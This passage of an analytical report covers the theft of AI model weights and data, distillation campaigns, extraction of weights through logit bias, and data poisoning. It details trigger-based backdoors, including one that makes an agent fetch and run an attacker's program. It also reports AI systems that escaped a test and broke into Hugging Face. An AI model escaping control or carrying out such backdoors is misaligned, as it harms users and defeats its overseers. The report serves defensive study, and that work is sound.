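Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, which invests in start-ups, and on three related companies. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according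 to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

So far, Ding's case is good evidence that an employee with business ambitions stole from his employer, but poor evidence of theft by the Chinese state. It is also unclear how much the files were worth to him. The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft of trade secrets, wording that would apply even if the company gained nothing. Zhisuan did develop software to help train AI models, but copying Google's supercomputer would have taken more chips and engineers than most start-ups can afford.

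In his ruling, Chhabria described the evidence as showing an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing hearing, he called the same conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but in either case one employee spent most of a year copying confidential files from one of the world's richest technology companies. A more careful thief might have left much less evidence.

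### Suppliers and autonomous intruders

Training data is especially exposed to theft from suppliers. RAND left it out of its study of weights partly because developers often collect data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over it. If a supplier keeps a copy of the data it sells, a thief can take that copy without access to the developer's systems. Data held by companies that run models for others is exposed in the same way. In the October 2026 breaches at Fireworks, intruders reached datasets there.

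Hugging Face is a target because it holds models and data for a large part of the industry. The July 2026 break-in there combined two of the most common kinds of attack, running unauthorised code and compromising credentials. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own AI systems, which had escaped from a test.

Such an intruder is hard to place on a scale based on numbers of people. The OC grades are based on the assumption that a larger operation needs more staff, so a group of ten cannot do the work of 100. AI agents that can do skilled hacking weaken that assumption, because anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of them. The staff numbers in the table may then underestimate what a small group can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered this possibility, as the labels they used to sort the experts' comments included attacks by autonomous agents and the removal of data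 by an AI system acting against its developer's intentions.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

No developer of a leading closed model appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole its weights. However, by 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Meta's model leaked in 2023 after the company gave the weights to approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024 after it gave the weights to an early customer. These leaks show that a developer cannot recall leaked weights, but they are not evidence that anyone can break into a company that has not shared its weights.

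The lack of a confirmed break-in is limited evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by the more advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and their tools can stay secret just as long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that a zero-day stays unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the developer of an attack tool first finds it. A company that discovers a theft may also have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

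How much the silence should count depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Let p be the probability one would otherwise give to a theft having happened, and q the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. Given that nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls to

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Suppose that p is 20 percent. If nine thefts in ten would become public, silence lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If only one in ten would, it lowers it to about 18 percent, which is hardly a change at all. (The starting figure of 20 percent is only an example.)

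The value of q differs from thief to thief. Criminals who want a ransom must tell the victim, and those who want to sell the weights must tell potential buyers, so their thefts have a fair chance of becoming known. Because the files are large, a developer also has some chance of detecting the transfer. A state that copied the weights to study them or run them on its own machines would have no reason to tell anyone. The lack of reported thefts is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals have not been stealing and selling leading models, but very weak evidence that intelligence services have not been stealing them.

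## Copying a model through its own answers

A rival can gain much of what a leading model offers without stealing its weights, because the developer sells access to the model's answers. Anyone with an account can attempt three kinds of copying. Distillation trains another model on the answers to copy the original's behaviour. Parameter extraction uses the answers to calculate some of the weights. Training-data extraction gets the model to repeat text it has memorised. The attacker never enters the developer's network, so defences against intruders do little to prevent these attacks.

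### How distillation works

A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next, and software then picks one. Distillation trains a "student" model to give the same probabilities as a "teacher". Write p(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some point in a text, and q(v) for the student's. A standard measure of the gap between them is

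D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where Σ adds up the results for every token in the vocabulary. D is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to tokens that the teacher favours. Training adjusts the student's weights to make D as small as possible, on average, over many prompts and many positions in each answer.

A developer that distils its own model can look up every p(v), but an outsider often sees only the finished text. The outsider therefore collects prompts and the teacher's answers to them, and trains the student to minimise

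L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is a prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and the bar means "given". The sum covers every token of every answer collected. L is small when the student would probably have written what the teacher wrote.

Both methods have the same goal. At any position, the average of −log q(v) over the tokens the teacher might pick is −Σ p(v) log q(v), which equals D(p ‖ q) − Σ p(v) log p(v). The last term depends only on the teacher, so training the student cannot change it. With enough answers, minimising L therefore also minimises D.

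Hiding the probabilities makes distillation more expensive, because the outsider needs more data, but does not prevent it. If the teacher gives a word a 70 percent probability, someone who can see the probabilities learns this from one query. Someone who sees only the chosen word needs about 100 repetitions of the query to estimate the probability with a typical error of 5 percentage points.

The student learns only from the answers to the questions the copier asked, and it needs a network, basic training and computing power of its own. According to a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power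 because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

Copiers can also use a teacher in ways the formula leaves out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that made its Claude models grade other answers against a set of criteria. The student then learns from the grades through reinforcement learning and does not need to imitate Claude's writing.

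### Recovering one layer of the weights

Distillation gives the copier a new model with different weights, but the original model's answers can also reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models through the public interface.

In its last step, a language model computes

z = W g(x).

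Here g(x) is the model's internal summary of the prompt x. It is a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. W is a table of weights with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result z is a list of scores, one per token, which the model turns into probabilities. The list of scores is much longer than the summary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

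The scores reveal the width because the long list contains no more independent information than the short one. A colour screen works in a similar way. It makes every colour by mixing three lights, so measuring any colour's brightness at a hundred wavelengths always gives a mixture of the same three patterns. Carlini and colleagues sent a model thousands of random prompts and counted the independent patterns in its scores. With Pythia 1.4B, a public model of width 2,048, the count rose with each new prompt and then levelled off, and their method estimated the width as 2,047.

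The same calculation recovers W only in a scrambled form, W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h table. If the model used W·G in place of W and multiplied its summary by the inverse of G, it would give the same scores, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which version the developer has.

No company that Carlini and colleagues knew of let customers see the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias", a number that raises or lowers the score of a chosen token. Together these two features were enough. The attacker takes the likeliest token, R, as a reference and adds a large bias B to four others, which pushes them into the top five. If y is the log probability that the interface reports, then for each boosted token i

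zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each log probability is a score minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so subtracting one log probability from another cancels that term. One query gives the attacker four scores relative to R, and the attacker repeats the process for the rest of the vocabulary.

The attack found the width of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) for $1 and that of babbage (2,048) for $2. Extracting the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the full layers of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do so. OpenAI, which had given permission for the research, confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

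OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed stopping customers from using the bias and seeing log probabilities in the same query, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing the bias would be safer, but customers have legitimate uses for it, such as restricting which words a model may produce. The researchers also proposed misleading the attacker by adding meaningless dimensions to the last layer, and they made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look as if it had a width of 1,024.

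This attack recovers only a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the model's 65 billion. They saw no obvious way to extract earlier layers, because the calculations before the last layer are not simple multiplications that an attacker can reverse. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last layer itself. The width can help someone estimate a model's total size, which developers often keep secret, but a rival would gain far more from distillation.

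### Recovering memorised text

A model can memorize some passages of its training data and reproduce them word for word. An attacker can find such passages by giving the model the opening of a document and checking whether its continuation matches the rest.

If a model gives each correct next token in a 100-token passage a probability of 99 percent, its chance of reproducing the passage without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 90 percent per token, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. A model is therefore likely to reproduce a long passage exactly only if it has memorised the passage almost perfectly, which is most likely for text that appears many times in the training data.

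Extracting training data matters most when the text is private, such as medical records or problems written by paid experts. An extracted passage from a famous book may interest its publisher, but a thief could have bought the book. An attacker who has never seen the private text may struggle to tell whether the model's output is real training data or invented, so extraction is a poor way to steal a whole dataset. Even one extracted passage can still harm the person it describes.

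### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The first detailed figures came in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies got round this through services that resell access.

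| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges, but some of its requests may have been especially useful for training. It asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student model the reasoning to imitate as well as the answer.

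Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, traces of the computer systems involved and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also said it had caught the MiniMax campaign while it was under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic was well placed to observe this activity, but it described the evidence without publishing the underlying records. It also used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported.

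It is impossible to tell from the number of exchanges alone how the answers were used. Chinese engineers might use Claude through a reseller to write code, as engineers elsewhere do. Anthropic would reply that the traffic did not look like ordinary work, because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. That makes training the most likely purpose, though it remains uncertain how much the answers contributed to any particular model.

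In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and can strip out guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic had warned in February that distilled models were also unlikely to keep its safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible because copiers choose their own prompts and can leave out those Claude would refuse. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to original changes in the model's design, according to NDTV's *China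 Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) to the three companies Anthropic named. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of their development work. They listed the American models each company had used and, for most of the companies, the skills it wanted to copy.

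The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates would still be wrong.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final run, so the people who quoted it as the full cost of the model are mainly at fault. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no cost estimate of their own and no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

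The advisory is also only partly independent of Anthropic's account. SecureWorld reports that the advisory repeats the claim about MiniMax's 24-hour switch and draws on companies' disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have confirmed these claims with intelligence they cannot publish, but the claims cannot be counted as a second set of observations.

Later in September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That is about 12 times the February total, though better detection and a different set of companies could account for part of the increase.

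The Reuters investigation gives more independent support. Khaleej Times reported that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These records describe researchers using American models to produce answers and code, and companies building software to automate the process. This is good evidence that distillation of American models is common in China, though it does not confirm the figures for particular companies.

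China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. It called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Much of this reply defends distillation rather than addressing whether the six companies used fraudulent accounts.

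### Is it theft?

Both sides agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

The clearest wrong is breach of contract. Anthropic accused the three companies of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as having "violated corporate law", which goes further than Anthropic's own words. A customer who breaks a contract is not necessarily a thief, and China's commerce ministry objects to the terms themselves, saying that some American developers abuse their market position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements. But a company that considers a seller's terms unfair can refuse or challenge them without using thousands of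 false identities.

Trade-secret law offers a stronger accusation but is harder to apply. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Act forbids acquiring that information by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates by studying it. A developer shows ordinary answers to every customer, so it would have trouble calling them secret. Learning a model's behaviour from those answers also looks much like reverse engineering. The developer's best argument would be that the copier misrepresented itself by using false identities to get the answers.

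Developers have a better case when the copier obtains something they deliberately withheld. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a campaign to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it worked through a task. The operators got the reasoning out by manipulating the model's interactions, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This is a breach of confidentiality in the ordinary sense, because no customer had permission to read the reasoning. Carlini and colleagues' recovery of model weights would also have been a breach if OpenAI had not agreed to the research.

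The strongest moral objection concerns the developers' own conduct. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that one could also accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of training on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books and scraped articles. A developer that defends training on other people's writing without permission can hardly claim that training on its model's answers is theft in itself, though it can still object to fraud and broken contracts. Even if developers did use material without authorisation, that would not excuse the copiers or make their copying lawful.

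The Chinese charge of a double standard is weaker. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the ministry itself said that China shares its models with American companies. Using a model its owner chose to share differs from using false accounts to reach a closed one. Still, the example shows that American companies also find it useful to learn from competitors' models.

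"Theft" is a fair word for extracting hidden reasoning or secret weights, but "fraudulent breach of contract" is more accurate for using false accounts to obtain ordinary answers. US officials seem to recognise a similar distinction, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", according to NDTV. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, according to Khaleej Times, but they made no concrete commitments.

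### Account checks and shared intelligence

The simplest defence is to find out who the customers are. Anthropic tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised developers to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* gives two further warning signs, constant use without idle periods and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts.

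Checks on single accounts can miss a campaign that spreads its requests across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, and a busy programmer might have as many. The number varied widely, though, and Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. The sign of a campaign is that many accounts ask for the same narrow skill. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

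Copiers also spread their requests across several developers and cloud companies, so no single company sees the whole campaign. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The three agencies want more of this sharing, but SecureWorld notes that they did not say who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would need. Competitors also have reasons to be careful about showing each other how customers use their products.

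Neither defence works well against people who buy records of other customers' conversations, a practice that Tom's Hardware describes. The original customers may be who they say they are and have no plan to train a model, so a developer that checks their identities may find nothing wrong.

Defences against distillation seem to be having some effect. An unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model, and Reuters reported that they had slowed Moonshot too, according to The Business Times. If this is right, it is also evidence that the companies relied on distillation. New US limits on overseas computing power also threaten these models, so it will be hard to tell which caused any later delays. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that anti-distillation measures mainly affect the refinement of existing models in the near term, while limits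 on computing power affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

### Altering answers to defeat the copier

Developers can also let suspected copiers continue but give them worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly changing the responses to suspected distillation attempts. Help Net Security's list of methods includes shallower reasoning, different routes to the same correct answer, inconsistent style and a silent switch to a less capable model. This defence resembles data poisoning, except that the developer supplies the bad examples and the copier collects them.

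The alterations have to be common enough to affect the student. Suppose that a copier collects many answers to one kind of question, and the developer has altered a fraction a of them. The student then learns to imitate the mixture

(1 − a)p + a·r,

where p describes the normal answers and r the altered ones. If the teacher normally gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and 10 percent of the collected answers come from a version that never gives it, the right answer still makes up 72 percent of what the student sees. A student that chooses the likeliest answer will usually get the question right. Scattered alterations therefore tend to wash out. (Behaviour tied to a rare trigger may survive much better, because few normal answers compete with it.)

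If the developer alters most of the answers, the copier is more likely to notice. The agencies reported that Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. A copier could also send the same questions through several accounts and compare the replies. The developer needs a change that these tests would miss but that would still damage a model trained on the answers. Silently switching the copier to a weaker model comes closest, because the answers are genuine but less useful for training.

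Researchers have looked for outputs that serve readers well but are of little use for training another model. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this kind that will not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. This is difficult because a clear and correct explanation is useful for both purposes. Hiding the model's reasoning deprives copiers of valuable training material, but it also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer. Differential privacy adds controlled noise to the outputs, and stronger protection can make the answers less accurate. Carlini and colleagues said that adding noise to a model's scores could stop their attack but might also make the model less useful.

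Altered answers cause more harm when the developer suspects the wrong customer. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that a detector flags 90 percent of copiers' accounts and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of a million accounts, it flags 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92 percent of those who receive worse answers are honest. The same problem arises whenever copiers are rare and the detector makes even a few mistakes.

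An honest customer who receives altered answers may go on trusting them, like the victim of an attacker who has tampered with the model, whereas one whose account is closed can complain or go to a competitor. The agencies advise developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but ordinary businesses get no such warning. SecureWorld notes that heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are being downgraded. The developer cannot easily reassure them, because any notice to honest customers that their answers have changed would also alert copiers.

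## What altered data or weights can make a model do

An attacker who can change a model's training data or weights can make the model perform worse, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, or make it work for the attacker, which they call subversion. Researchers have done both in experiments, mostly on small models and with simple hidden behaviours. Nobody appears to have shown that an attacker could give a model a broad, lasting loyalty and keep it secret.

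### Sabotage

A sabotaged model may reason less well, manage long tasks badly or need more computing power for the same answer. Banerjee and Aarne think developers would notice fairly easily, because developers measure performance all the time. The two also think states have little reason to attempt sabotage until AI matters more to weapons. In his own blog post, Banerjee is less sure about detection, because an attack could damage a model's real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and a developer who saw a drop might struggle to find the cause.

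How much damage bad data does depends on how much of it there is. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. When a fraction ε of the training data is corrupt, perplexity on clean text rises by a proportion of roughly

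Δ = C εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a is 1, an attacker who corrupts a tenth as much data does a tenth of the damage. If a is 0.5, the damage falls only to about a third.

An outsider who wants to sabotage a large model therefore needs a lot of bad text. One percent of a 260-billion-token dataset is 2.6 billion tokens, and all of that text has to get past the developer's filters. An insider who can corrupt the cleaned dataset directly has a much easier job.

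### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion: general bias, backdoors and secret loyalties.

A biased model favours some country, party or product whenever the subject comes up. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted such preferences in small models by adding text to the kind of public discussion that models train on. With 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, a 65-million-parameter model preferred the promoted member of a pair 73.9 percent of the time, up from 55.3 percent. After the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, this rise shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40 percent of the original effect. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 percent of the effect survived.

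Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying form, because evaluators can find it by asking many questions on political subjects. Banerjee found no good evidence that anyone had biased a widely used model in this way. But testing for bias requires some agreement about what a neutral answer would be, which is hard to get in politics.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors many times. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws whenever it recognises American software, but Banerjee doubts that it would go unnoticed, since testing would probably reveal such a common trigger. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the phrase.

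This trade-off is real, though it favours the attacker more than Banerjee suggests. If the trigger appears in a fraction f of requests, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in one of every 1,000 requests, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is less than 1 in 20,000, but if it appears in one of every million, the chance is 99 percent. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the testers would recognise the bad behaviour. Even the rarer trigger would appear in about 1,000 of the billion requests that a popular model may handle. An attacker can also put the trigger in a place that matters, such as the code of a company they have already broken into.

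A secretly loyal model would need no trigger. It would look for chances to help its hidden master in any situation, and choose its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to do this, but that future models may have them.

### Where an attacker can make the change

There are four main places to alter a model, and an attacker generally needs more access to get more control.

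| What the attacker alters | Access needed | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | The ability to publish online | Low, since the developer may filter out the text or train away its effect |
| Private data used after the main training run | Usually an insider or an intruder | Higher, since the attacker can study the filters and write examples to pass them |
| The weight file | Permission to change the file, or an altered copy that victims will accept | High, since the attacker can test the altered model first |
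| The model in service | Access to the systems that run it | Nearly complete, since the attacker supplies the whole model |

Someone who poisons public data does not need to contact the developer, but cannot know whether the developer will collect the text and keep it, or whether training on it will have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray".

Private data usually comes from staff and contractors. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check it less strictly than web pages because they worry less about insiders. Outsiders can sometimes influence it too. If a developer trains on user ratings, they can draw bad answers out of its chatbot and give them a thumbs-up. Altered data may also contain nothing obvious for a filter to find. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers told a model to like owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second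 model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. This works only when both models come from the same base model. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on the character of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals, which were nowhere in its training examples.

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights fairly easy to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise, which makes the model's errors jump compared with earlier saved versions. These are crude forms of sabotage, but an attacker who wants a backdoor can adjust the weights so that ordinary performance hardly changes. To detect this, the developer would have to compare the file itself with a trusted record.

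An attacker can train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the one in service. This bypasses the real model's training process, so clean training data offers no protection against it.

Attackers usually need privileged access to control a model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the result. The attack works only if someone chooses the altered copy over the original.

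### How 250 documents were enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning the main training run assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

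Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This is a backdoor because it depends on a trigger, although its effect resembles sabotage. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it straight after the main training run. They gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

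With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so their share of the data was

- 420,000 / 12 billion, or 0.0035 percent, for the 600-million-parameter model
- 420,000 / 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

If the attack had needed the same share of the training data for both models, poisoning the larger one would have taken about 5,400 documents. At the 0.1 percent that earlier researchers had assumed, it would have taken about 155,000.

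Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether these made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (trained the finished model a little further) to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

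Retellings have made the number 250 sound more general than it is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the model only learned to write gibberish, which is much simpler than learning to steal data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment does not show how many an attacker would have to publish for 250 to get through a developer's filters. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives realistic safety training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

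### Whether a backdoor survives safety training

After the main training run, developers train a language model much further before releasing it, which might remove anything an outsider had planted. Banerjee notes that Anthropic had already shown that some backdoors survive standard safety training, but the researchers planted those backdoors after the main run, which an outsider could not do.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the outsider's case. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. This training began with worked examples, then used preferences between safer and less safe answers, and ended with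 reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. This is much more useful to an attacker than gibberish, because the attacker can replace the program at any time without altering the model again.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to do anything else after poisoning the data. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command for 92.7 percent of the test prompts when the trigger was the company name, and for 10.5 percent when it was the rare string.

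Those figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that did so on 8 percent of attempts at every prompt would get nearly the same score, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success across many users and sessions, but the figures do not mean the agent obeyed nine times out of ten.

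The safety training had almost no effect on the backdoor. With the company-name trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0 percent after the worked examples, 91.3 percent after the preference training and 92.7 percent at the end. Before any of this training the backdoor was barely visible, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The developer's own clean training taught the model that format, which made the backdoor visible.

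Ordinary tests would also have missed the poisoning. On similar prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and their average scores on standard benchmarks were within one point of clean models' scores. Documents that described the trigger and the command in plain prose usually worked better than imitation conversations, so a filter that looks for text resembling chatbot transcripts would miss the more effective documents.

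At 0.1 percent, the poison amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues used in their 250 documents. The largest model still occasionally issued the command when the share fell to 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. So a more dangerous behaviour does not always need vastly more data, although an attacker would want it to work more than occasionally.

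This is the best evidence so far that an outsider's backdoor can survive clean training, but it comes from small models. The preference training used a single public dataset, and a large developer would probably train for longer and test specifically for dangerous commands.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The main result of Souly and colleagues is that the same 250 documents poisoned models of every size about equally well, although Banerjee and Aarne cite the work as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable.

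The two claims differ in what stays fixed. The strength of an attack may depend on the number of poisoned documents, the amount of clean data and the size of the model. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and increased clean data and model size together, as developers do. To test whether size itself makes a model more vulnerable, an experimenter has to keep all the data fixed and change only the model's size.

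Both claims could be true if a larger model learned more from each poisoned document while its additional clean data diluted the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest something like this, but when they trained models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of data, the attack worked about as well, which suggests that extra clean data does little to dilute the poison. Their test also couldn't detect small differences in the number of documents needed. 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the threshold could be 120 for one model and 240 for another.

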